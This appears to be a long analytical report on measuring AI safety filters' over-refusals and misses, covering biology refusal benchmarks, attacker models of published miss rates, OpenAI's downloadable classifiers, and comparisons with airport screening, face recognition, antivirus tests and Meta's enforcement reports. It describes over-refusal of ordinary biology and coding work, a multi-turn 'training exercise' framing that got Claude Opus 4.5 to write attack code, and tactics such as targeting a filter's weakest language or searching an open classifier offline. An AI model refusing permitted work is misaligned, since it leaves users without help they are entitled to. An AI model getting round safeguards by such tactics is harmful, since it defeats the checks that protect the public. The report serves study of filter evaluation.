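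Anthropic's session average could not have revealed this problem. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 20 sessions and the classifiers interrupt 5% of the 20,000 sessions. Every person might lose one session, which is a nuisance, or 50 people might lose all 20, which makes the product useless to them. The average is 5% in both cases. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by counting the accounts on which the classifiers fire in most sessions, but outsiders have no way to do this. A benchmark run from a fresh account with no epidemiology tools would also have missed Famulare's problem.

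The choice of client software also affected other biologists. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on the company's biology benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a client called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark unrelated to biosecurity. A false-positive rate measured in one client therefore poorly predicts the rate in another, even with the same model and tasks.

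LatchBio's results also show that a block can waste work the model has already done. In its benchmarks outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started on the analysis, and half of those runs had already produced about 1,900 tokens or more. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. But it never refused a task about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, so a lab that works on zebrafish might have no complaint about the same filter.

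### Benchmarks that test for both mistakes

The studies of Fable 5 mostly reused exams written for other purposes, but researchers have also built tests specifically for over-refusal. An early one, XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), combines harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), with contrasting questions that really are unsafe. OR-Bench applied the idea to 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, according to the review of earlier work in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). One would expect this if models differed mainly in how cautious they were and much less in how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart.

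Two successors from 2025 tested whether models could avoid this trade-off. FalseReject covers 44 categories of sensitive subjects and includes training data. It found that training a model to reason through requests on these subjects reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. FORTRESS pairs each attack with a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything cannot score well on both halves.

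BioTIER applies the same principle to biology. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, had 15 experts write 542 prompts and accepted each one only when the reviewers agreed on it. Models should refuse 249 because answering them could contribute to a catastrophe, and another 149 because they concern dual-use research that only vetted scientists should get help with. Models should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some are close to the boundary.

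In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in the BioTIER test and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio says the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The 66% may not measure all of OpenAI's safeguards, because SecureBio's summary does not say explicitly whether OpenAI's biology filters were on. OpenAI had turned them off for SecureBio's pre-release tests of the model's abilities, but SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release and presents it as a test of the safeguards, which suggests that they were on. If they were off, the 66% describes only the main model's own refusals, and the complete system would presumably have stopped more.

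The interpretation of the 66% also depends on which prompts count as "high-risk." If it covers all 398 prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse, Sol refused about 263 of them. Those could include all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and only 14 of the dual-use ones, in which case the disagreement would be mostly about policy. If the 66% covers only the most dangerous group, Sol answered about 85 prompts that SecureBio considers potentially catastrophic. OpenAI measured 94.8% recall for the GPT-5.6 biology monitor, but it used different material and its own definition of harm, so that figure does not settle the question.

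A few prompts can determine a false-positive rate, as SecureBio's later comparison of Sol with GPT-6 Astra shows. If SecureBio used the 144 harmless prompts in the published set, Astra's rate of 4.7% is about seven refusals and Sol's 1% is one or two. The difference in misses (17.1% against 33.8%) is much more reliable because it amounts to dozens of prompts.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on prompts about biological research, warns against ranking models by how often they refuse. It also uses Youden's J, a measure that in its usual form is

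*J* = recall − false-positive rate

A model that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1, so its *J* is 0, the same as for a model that refuses nothing. On SecureBio's figures, Astra has a *J* of about 0.78 and Sol about 0.65, so Astra was better at separating the two kinds of prompt, not just stricter. But *J* weights the two rates equally, and a biologist who never asks about weapons would still prefer Sol for its lower false-positive rate.

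Direct questions are also easier to judge than research tasks in which the danger is hidden. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and client software on routine laboratory tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard. The agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks and missed many of the hazards. A suspicious keyword could lead to a refusal, while a threat hidden in a protein structure file could go unnoticed. Some agents found hidden threats when they could reason about the biology. A filter that reacts to words makes both kinds of mistake, and moving its threshold cannot fix both.

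Outsiders have also found failures where a developer reported none. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a test. An independent audit then used an AI agent to hold conversations of up to 30 turns with Claude models. The agent presented an attack on industrial control systems as a training exercise, and Opus 4.5 wrote about 600 lines of working attack code. Even for requests like those in Anthropic's test, 150 straight refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. More importantly, the agent could change its approach after each answer, whereas the requests in Anthropic's test were fixed. The audit does not give a miss rate either, because the agent tested most rules in only one conversation each.

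### What outsiders cannot obtain

The outside evidence is much better on false positives than on misses. Only the developer sees the traffic, so outsiders can't measure how many harmful requests get through in real use. An outsider can write 398 dangerous prompts but doesn't know how often attackers send similar ones or how they disguise them.

Outsiders also lack the developer's labels. A tester can see that the classifier blocked 11 of 15 virology questions, but not whether Anthropic wanted it to. Some of those blocks may have been deliberate, others part of the safety margin, and the rest mistakes. The policy area in the API's response does not distinguish between them. Whether a block was intended is obvious enough for high-school biology, so the outside studies are most convincing on ordinary schoolwork and health questions and least convincing on professional research.

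Filters also change faster than researchers can study them. Adiniaev and colleagues had four days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and they typed in every question by hand. The model returned in July with an additional classifier, trained in response to the cybersecurity bypass. Anthropic had warned that false alarms would increase but gave no figure for the increase. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives indirect evidence. On the company's test of debugging with data from running systems, the model's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on another set of coding tasks fell by only two points. Mercor attributes the larger drop to the added safeguards. This suggests that false alarms increased substantially for some programmers, but the drop can't be read as a false-positive rate, because one blocked step can ruin a long task and another may do no damage.

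Some evaluators could not test Fable 5 under Anthropic's terms, which required all users to let the company keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

Measuring misses properly would also require permission to send harmful requests in bulk. If a filter misses about 1% of them, a tester needs about 1,500 harmful prompts to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. That is nearly four times as many as BioTIER contains, and getting separate rates for different subjects or disguises would take more. An ordinary account that sent them would look like an attacker's to the developer's monitoring. OpenAI restricts or bans such accounts, so a tester without an agreement might lose access long before finishing.

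## Would attackers benefit? Open filters, airport screening, face recognition and antivirus tests

Outsiders can count the harmless requests a filter blocks but can seldom count the harmful ones it misses, so most miss rates will become public only if developers publish them. Developers worry that attackers would read them too. OpenAI gave this reason for leaving details of its internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards out of the public system card. How much an attacker could gain depends on exactly what a developer publishes.

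### From an overall rate to the classifier itself

| What the developer publishes | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | roughly how many attempts an average attack needs |
| Miss rates by topic or language | where the filter is weakest |
| Categories of blocked and allowed requests | what the filter is supposed to catch |
| Threshold | almost nothing, unless the attacker also sees scores |
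| Test items with their results | particular requests that get through |
| The classifier itself | how any request would fare, tested in private |

Knowing that the threshold is 0.7 doesn't help an attacker who cannot see a request's score. The scores are far more sensitive than the threshold, because if the system returned one with every answer, an attacker could see whether a change of wording had brought a request closer to passing. Test items are also sensitive because, once they are public, a developer can train a classifier on them, and the results then no longer measure how it handles new requests.

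False-positive rates hardly appear in this discussion because they are of little use to an attacker. An attacker who reads that a filter blocks 5% of harmless chemistry questions learns at most that it is strict about chemistry. The argument for secrecy therefore applies mainly to misses and gives developers little reason to withhold false-positive rates.

### A simple model of an attacker

Suppose that each attempt gets past the filter with probability *m*, that attempts are independent, and that the developer closes the account after ten of them. The chance of at least one success is

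*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^10

| Miss rate *m* | Chance of a success with one account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% | 7 |
| 5% | about 40% | 2 |
| 20% | about 89% | 1 |

An overall rate can affect whether someone tries at all. If a success is worth *V* to the attacker and an account costs *K*, including the risk of getting caught, trying is worthwhile when *P* is greater than *K*/*V*. For an attacker who is unsure whether *m* is 1% or 5%, learning the true rate can change the decision only if *K*/*V* lies between about 10% and 40%. In that range, a published rate of 5% encourages an attempt and a rate of 1% deters it. Someone who values success at 100 times the cost of an account will try in either case.

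An attacker could also estimate the rate without the developer's help, but ruling out a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 blocked attempts in a row, or six accounts' worth. A published overall rate saves the attacker that effort. But an attacker who makes 59 attempts at a filter with a 5% miss rate has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and would then already have what they wanted.

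A breakdown of error rates helps an attacker more than an average does. Suppose a filter works in five languages and misses 1% of harmful requests in four of them and 21% in the fifth, for an average of 5%. An attacker who knows only the average and makes two attempts in each language has about a 42% chance of getting at least one request through. An attacker who has read the breakdown can make all ten attempts in the weakest language, which raises the chance to about 91%.

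This works because an attacker can translate a request and still get the same help. Switching topics is harder, since a person who wants to attack a power station gains nothing from learning that the filter is weak on toxins. Publishing miss rates by language is therefore riskier than publishing them by broad topic, but a breakdown by narrow topic can still be dangerous if an attacker could cause the same harm in several ways.

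### Where the model fails

A real attacker's attempts are not independent. A miss rate of 1% might mean that every attacker has a 1% chance each time, or that one attacker in 50 has a technique that works half the time and the others never succeed. In the second case, only about 2% of attackers get through within ten attempts, instead of 10%, but those with the technique almost always get through. Attackers with or without the technique would misjudge their own chances if they relied on the published average.

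Attackers also learn from each block. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each block helps the attacker raise that chance by half, the tenth attempt has a 38% chance. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 73%, compared with 10% without learning. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows that feedback on individual requests, which a published average does not give, can matter much more than the initial success rate. Anthropic made a related argument for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards, a decision it later reversed.

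An attacker may also get more than ten attempts by opening new accounts. But one success may not be enough to do harm. OpenAI assumed in its threat model for ChatGPT agent that an attacker would need weeks or months of questioning.

### OpenAI's downloadable classifiers

OpenAI released far more than an error rate in October 2025, when it made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers free to download. Anyone who downloads a classifier can test as many prompts against it as they like. If only one prompt in 10,000 gets past it, an attacker who tries 100,000 on a private computer will almost certainly find one, and the developer won't see the failed attempts. Nolan (2025) describes this kind of automated search in *OpenAI's new safety tools* and adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

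David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that the release would make it easier to get around the classifiers and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but thought sharing how defences work produces stronger ones in the long term. Mavroudis also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own products low, because it has other safeguards and teams that keep testing them.

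Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a different case for the release. He said that determined attackers would succeed anyway, and that the initiative had recently come across, without looking for one, a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. On this view, a filter mainly stops less determined people. A published error rate could most easily encourage or deter those same people, but it would be no use to an attacker who already had such a method.

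Downloading the released classifiers does not reveal the policies OpenAI uses in its own filters, because the classifiers apply whatever written policy their operator supplies. But OpenAI's technical report also included a score for the safety reasoner the company runs internally. That model scored 52.2% on the multi-policy test described earlier, compared with 46.3% for the larger open classifier. OpenAI evidently did not think that publishing this figure would endanger its products. The score is hard for an attacker to use, since it combines misses with false alarms and covers many policies at once.

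OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform the open ones. It broke down one set of results by language. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger classifier answered 85.3% of translated exam questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. These scores measure general ability in a chat, and OpenAI notes that they do not directly assess how well the model classifies content. But they come closer to showing where a filter might be weak than an overall miss rate would.

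### Anthropic's list of blocked requests and its severity scale

Anthropic has kept Fable 5's classifiers private but has published a detailed account of what the cybersecurity ones are for. It lists nine kinds of prohibited work, nine of high-risk dual use, three of low-risk dual use and fourteen of benign use. It also names activities that these classifiers do not cover, such as fraud without a technical component and cheating in games, though other classifiers block some of them.

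The list helps security professionals predict which tasks Fable 5 will interrupt. Attackers can also learn from it what Anthropic intends to block, which helps them plan more than an average error rate would. However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change. Requests in a prohibited category can also get through, and only a miss rate would show how often they do.

In the same post, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a technique on the four questions described earlier, and the total determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but cannot lower it. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

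On the draft scale, keeping techniques secret matters most. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a technique can therefore raise its severity. Publishing the filter's overall miss rate would not change any of the four scores, because it doesn't make a particular technique more powerful or easier to find. A breakdown of the miss rate that pointed to a weak area might make a technique easier to find.

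The scale also shows why a miss rate alone is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. Suppose the factor is five, so that one critical miss does as much harm as 125 low-severity ones. A filter that misses ten low-severity requests in a thousand then allows far less harm than one that misses a single critical request in a thousand, although its miss rate is ten times as high. Readers could see this difference if the rates were broken down by severity. Attackers could also learn whether the filter has let through anything worth looking for, but not how to find it.

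### Airport screening: secret rates and repeated leaks

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 440 airports, and undercover testers regularly try to carry mock bombs and weapons past its officers. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, classifies the detection rates from these tests and the weaknesses they reveal. The public knows some of the figures only through leaks.

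*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported on June 1, 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. With so few tests, the underlying failure rate could have been anywhere from about 88% to 99%. The testers were also unusually capable. A former head of the TSA had called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures exactly. Ordinary smugglers would presumably have done worse, so an attacker who expected a 96% chance of success would have been overconfident.

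Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned the TSA's acting head that same Monday and ordered the agency to revise its procedures, retrain officers and retest equipment, according to AP's *Homeland to revise airport screening; TSA head reassigned* (2015). GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015) reports that Johnson did not confirm the leaked figure and noted that the results were classified.

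The leak does not account for all of the TSA's changes. Fishel and colleagues quote a department statement that Johnson had ordered changes after learning of the initial findings, and that several were already in place. John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, likewise told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) that changes began well before the audit was final. But he also contrasted the TSA's strong response with its reaction to earlier covert tests. His office had run eight such audits since 2004. By June 2016 the TSA had a list of 22 major corrective actions, although 21 of 22 recommendations remained open.

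The TSA already knew about the problem and had not fixed it. Roth told a House subcommittee that the results had not surprised the agency because its own tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Public embarrassment may have added pressure that internal knowledge had not, though the timing makes it hard to separate the effect of the leak from that of the audit.

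Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that the TSA failed more than half of a new round of undercover tests. When asked whether the failure rate was 80%, their source replied, "You are in the ballpark." If both leaks were accurate, the detection rate rose from about 4% to about 20%, but the two rounds may have used different methods. In 2019, GAO found that since 2015 TSA inspectors had referred nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

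In a more recent case, secrecy made a security flaw harder to fix. In July 2025 the department let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general's undercover tests then raised concerns that scanners could miss threats hidden in footwear. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The inspector general could not properly discuss the work with the TSA, which had to act on it, and the recommendations were still unresolved in March 2026. The department disputes the inspector general's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

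After the press reports, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA withdraw the policy immediately, as WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026) describes. This leak was more dangerous than the 2015 leak of an overall failure rate, which gave attackers no method, because it identified a specific gap that the TSA had not shown it had closed. There was a good reason to keep the finding from the public until the TSA had fixed the gap, but there was no good reason to keep it from the TSA.

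Secrecy also hurts the public debate. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, Rahmanan (2026) interviewed the aviation security professor Jeffrey Price, who objects to judging today's checkpoints by old government findings because technology and procedures have changed, and who wants more recent testing. While the department classifies new results, critics and defenders of the TSA will keep arguing from leaks that are about a decade old.

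The comparison with AI filters has limits, because a person caught at a checkpoint may go to prison, while a person blocked by a filter can usually try again, at worst from another account. An airport attacker effectively gets one attempt, so the chance of success is *m*, and a published rate should influence the decision to attack more than it would for an AI system. If a leaked failure rate of 96% did not lead to attacks on airports, a published miss rate of 5% seems less likely to lead to attacks on a chatbot. But far more people can type a prompt than can build a bomb, so a weaker incentive could still tempt more people.

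### Face recognition: error rates without the weak points

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes error rates for security software but withholds some of what attackers would want to know. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 algorithms, from 45 developers, that try to detect when someone is deceiving a camera, for example with a mask or a photograph of another person. The tests used about 20,000 images of such attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces.

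The researchers reported how many attacks each algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces, and how many genuine faces it flagged when it missed 1% of attacks. Anthropic's 2026 paper compared classifiers in a similar way, by fixing how much ordinary traffic each one refused. The best results for still images of people impersonating someone else were:

| Type of attack | Lowest miss rate at 1% false alarms | Lowest false-alarm rate at 1% misses |
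|---|---|---|
| Photo print or replay | 0% | 0.01% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Type 7 (unnamed) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (unnamed) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (unnamed) | 13% | 20% |

Ngan and colleagues named an attack only if several developers could detect it well, which left six of the nine types unnamed. They also kept the test images on computers that NIST controls. They say they hid the types to encourage defences against unknown attacks and to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. All nine methods are described publicly, so an attacker could try each one, but could not learn from the report which works best.

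An AI developer could do the same by publishing miss rates for "topic A" to "topic F" and naming only the topics where the filter performs well. Readers would see the worst miss rate without learning which topic it belongs to. The drawback is that customers wouldn't learn this either. A bank that reads about a 13% miss rate for an unnamed attack can't tell whether its own branches are exposed to it, and would have to ask NIST or the vendor.

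NIST is more open about errors in matching faces. Here a false match is the security failure, because the software has accepted one person as another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false-match rate is 0.003%, then lists the rates for the best and worst groups by age, sex and region of birth. An impostor could learn from the table which groups the software confuses most often. But impostors can't easily change their own age or origin, so the breakdown helps them less than a breakdown by language would help someone attacking a chatbot. NIST's breakdown is very useful to a border agency that wants to know whether its software works equally well for everyone.

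Vendors keep submitting their software despite this exposure. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports new entries from half a dozen returning developers and two newcomers, and ranks one returning vendor by how often its software fails to match two images of the same person. Published results give these companies something to compete on, which AI developers lack as long as each chooses its own test.

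### Antivirus tests: both errors, published by an outsider

Antivirus software is closer to an AI filter, since it has to separate harmful files from harmless ones while attackers keep changing what they send. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives publishes how well named products block harmful files and avoid flagging harmless ones. Its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and lowered the awards of those with many false alarms, so a vendor couldn't earn a top award by blocking everything. A separate appendix, *Details of False Alarms* (AV-Comparatives, 2026), states that "No product is immune from false positives".

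The published differences are often too small to guide an attacker. According to a forum discussion of the results, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 test cases with no false positives, and a product from ESET blocked 98.5% with two false positives. Chance could easily produce that difference of two missed threats, so a malware author would learn almost nothing about which product is easier to get past.

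Malware authors can learn more by installing an antivirus product and trying files against it in private than they can from a published rate. Attackers can do the same with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-safeguard. The comparison is weaker for filters that run on a developer's own servers, because the developer can see each attempt and may close the attacker's account. A published rate therefore adds less to what malware authors already know than it would add to what attackers know about Fable 5.

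Independent testing also matters. AV-Comparatives and NIST run the same test on every product, so the figures are comparable and vendors cannot be suspected of choosing easy cases. AI developers mostly test their own classifiers and filters, so customers cannot compare them this way.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

An old dispute about secrecy in security underlies these cases. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design. If a cipher depends on a secret design, its users may not find out when the design has leaked. Mavroudis argues similarly for open classifiers, saying that many outside experts can find and repair weaknesses that a small team would overlook.

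Anthropic applies a version of this reasoning to software flaws, writing that defenders gain more from responsible public disclosure than attackers do. That argument depends on repair, because the published description does little harm once a company has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the update.

The principle applies less well to a statistical filter than to a cipher. A good cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and knowing the design doesn't help an attacker guess the right one. A classifier has no key. It learns from examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it makes some mistakes, and anyone with a copy can search for them. Developers can retrain the classifier on the mistakes they find, but they cannot list every possible attack in advance. Ngan and colleagues describe the attacks on face recognition as an "open-ended" set that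 depends on the attacker's effort and ingenuity. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects further jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

This is a good reason not to publish a classifier's weights, its known failures or the names of its weakest topics before the developer has dealt with them, but a poor reason to withhold an overall miss rate. Kerckhoffs was concerned with enemies who have the whole design, and an average reveals far less. If a filter were safe only because attackers did not know how often it fails, they could undermine it with 59 blocked attempts from a handful of accounts.

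The principle can also help developers decide what to keep secret. Material they can replace after a leak, such as private test items, is most like a key. Attack techniques that still work also need to stay secret, but only until the developer has blocked them. An overall error rate doesn't need to be secret, and it goes out of date with the next retraining.

### Has a published rate led to an attack?

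None of the sources on these open filters, airports, face recognition systems or antivirus products reports an attack that resulted from a published or leaked error rate. This is some evidence that the airport leak didn't help attackers, because Rahmanan was looking for faults in the TSA's record 11 years after the 67 failures were leaked and mentions no attacker who used the figure. It is almost no evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard, because Nolan wrote only about a week after the release.

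Attackers also seldom explain how they chose a target, so even if publishing an error rate led to an attack, the link would be hard to see. Evidence from red teaming suggests the link would be weak for AI filters. Red teamers needed 30 hours of work to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 system, and a published error rate would not have given them the technique.

Any attacks that publication prevents would be just as hard to see. Price argued to Rahmanan that even primitive screening deterred hijackers, noting that hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening. The drop may have had other causes. If screening did deter hijackers, it presumably did so without their knowing its detection rate. A developer might deter some attackers by publishing a low miss rate, but publishing a high one might remove some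 of the deterrence that attackers' ignorance now provides.

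## Meta's enforcement reports: years of counts, few error rates

Social media companies have published figures about their filters for longer than AI developers have. Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) dates the company's first Community Standards Enforcement Report, on Facebook, to May 2018. According to Kieran Maynard's independent data set, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, no law requires the report, which covers about 16 policy areas. The report gives quarterly figures, but since 2026 Meta has published it twice a year to match the schedule of the EU's Digital Services Act, which also requires platforms to report on the accuracy of automated moderation. For more than seven years, Meta's report did not include how often the company removed posts by mistake.

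### What Meta counts

| Metric | What it measures | First included |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | posts, photos and other items that Meta removed or covered with a warning screen | 2018 |
| Proactive rate | share of those items that Meta acted on before anyone reported them | 2018 |
| Prevalence | estimated share of views that land on violating content | 2018 |
| Appealed content | actioned items that users contested | 2019 |
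| Restored content | actioned items that Meta later put back | 2019 |

The proactive rate is often very high, but it doesn't measure accuracy. It is the share of items Meta acted on that it found before users reported them, and it would be the same if every action had been wrong. False alarms can raise it. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 violating posts and finds 900 of them before anyone reports them, for a proactive rate of 90%. If a faulty classifier then removes 1,000 harmless posts that nobody had reported, the rate rises to 95% (1,900 of 2,000), while precision falls from 100% to 50%. The rate also leaves out violating posts that neither Meta nor any user notices, because Meta never acts on them.

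Readers can easily mistake such a share for recall. YouTube wrote in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content on the site. YouTube's enforcement reports give the share of removed videos that automated systems flagged first, so the 94% is probably a share of removals rather than of all violating content.

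The accounting firm EY examined Meta's metrics for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion attached to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly by its own stated criteria, and warned that other acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements". The audit is a reason to trust the counts, but none of the metrics was an accuracy rate, so it is not evidence that Meta's removals were correct.

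### The 2019 advisers and Facebook's reply

In 2018, Facebook, as Meta was then called, had set up a panel of outside experts to assess the report. The panel, called the Data Transparency Advisory Group, consisted of seven academics from fields such as criminology, law and economics, and was chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) explains that Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they wrote anything, so their pay could not depend on their findings. They could question Facebook's engineers and see confidential breakdowns, but they did not audit the underlying data.

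The group judged the existing metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to crime statistics. The first of its 15 recommendations was that Facebook release accuracy rates. Davy reports that the group wanted precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. It also wanted Facebook to publish how often appeals succeeded, but warned that this rate "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

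Facebook soon added appeals and restorations to its report, but not a measure of accuracy. In *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the company argued that it is hard to define a correct decision because reasonable people disagree about whether some "ambiguous" content breaks the rules. It said it was looking for a measure that would be reliable whether or not it included such content.

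Disagreement between reviewers is itself something a company can measure. Suppose that two reviewers independently check 1,000 removed posts, with these results:

| Reviewers' judgment | Posts |
|---|---|
| Both say the post broke the rules | 850 |
| Both say it did not | 50 |
| They disagree | 100 |

Precision is then 85% if every disputed post counts as a mistake and 95% if none does. If the disputed posts are excluded, it is 850 out of 900, or about 94%. Facebook could have published all three figures and the 10% disagreement rate, and readers would have seen how much precision depended on the disputed posts.

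Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are, because reviewers who both mark nearly everything as violating will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *A* for the observed agreement and *E* for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

In the example, *A* is 0.90. If the reviewers split their disagreements evenly, each marks 90% of the posts as violating, so *E* is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That makes κ about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

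Facebook's position was also inconsistent. Ambiguous content also affects prevalence, which Facebook already published, because reviewers have to decide whether each item in a sample breaks the rules. Facebook was already auditing its own accuracy, and Plumb (2019), writing on the company's behalf in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reported that the group had found these audits well designed, if the company carried them out as described.

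Facebook had a better case against the recommendation that it also compare reviewers' decisions with users' own reading of the rules. Its research suggested that users often did not know the rules, and the company could act on only a very small share of their reports. The comparison could still have shown where the rules differed from users' expectations, which is useful to know even if Facebook would not call those cases errors.

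### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Davy uses an example from late 2024 to show what readers can infer without an accuracy figure. Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this material, Meta might have become better at finding it, or it might have acted against more harmless posts. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so Davy infers that at least some of the increase in actions was unjustified.

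This inference is about the number of mistakes, and the error rate may or may not have changed. Let *N* be the number of actions, *e* the share that were wrong and *w* the share of wrongly affected users who appeal. If Meta decides every appeal correctly, the number of successful appeals is

*S* = *N* × *e* × *w*

If *N* and *S* both double, *e* × *w* stays the same. So if wrongly affected users appealed as readily as before, the error rate did not change. But total appeals stayed level while actions doubled, so users appealed about half as often per action. If wrongly affected users also appealed about half as often, the error rate doubled.

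Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) shows that the prevalence of nudity fell that quarter on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed to adjustments in its automated detection. If the adjustments made detection stricter, that would explain why Meta also made more mistakes.

The share of appeals that succeed is an even worse guide to the error rate. If *c* is the share of correctly affected users who appeal anyway, the reversal rate is

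reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

With a true error rate of 10% in every case, it can take almost any value:

| Wrongly affected users who appeal | Correctly affected users who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 53% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 6% | 4% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when people whose content was wrongly removed appeal as often as people whose content was rightly removed. Davy notes that people and groups differ considerably in how likely they are to appeal. A shop whose advertisement is removed has more reason to appeal than a teenager whose joke is removed, and a spammer might appeal every removal. AI developers face the same bias if they estimate false positives from users' complaints.

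Dividing restorations by all actions gives a rough lower limit on the error rate, since a restoration usually means Meta has conceded a mistake. The limit is rough because Meta also restores content when circumstances change.

### Fewer mistakes after January 2025

Meta came to believe that it was removing too much. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in December 2024 that "our error rates are too high" (quoted in Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*). In January 2025, the company announced that it would focus automated enforcement on illegal and severe content and rely more on users' reports for the rest. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten actions may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

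Meta turned off some error-prone automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said they had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis.

These figures refer to the number of mistakes, which also falls when a company removes less. At a precision of 85%, a company that removes 100 million posts makes 15 million mistakes. If it removes only 25 million at the same precision, it makes 3.75 million, a cut of 75% without any gain in accuracy. Meta acted on less content in many policy areas in early 2025, so its reduction probably came from both greater accuracy and less enforcement. The proactive rate also fell in many of these areas, partly because of the changes that reduced mistakes. A reader who took that rate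 as a measure of quality would have thought Meta's systems were getting worse.

### The precision figure

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a worldwide precision figure for the first time, and the company has since updated it. Davy's statement that Meta did not release its own estimates of precision is therefore out of date.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
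|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | over 90% | over 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | around 91% | around 92% |

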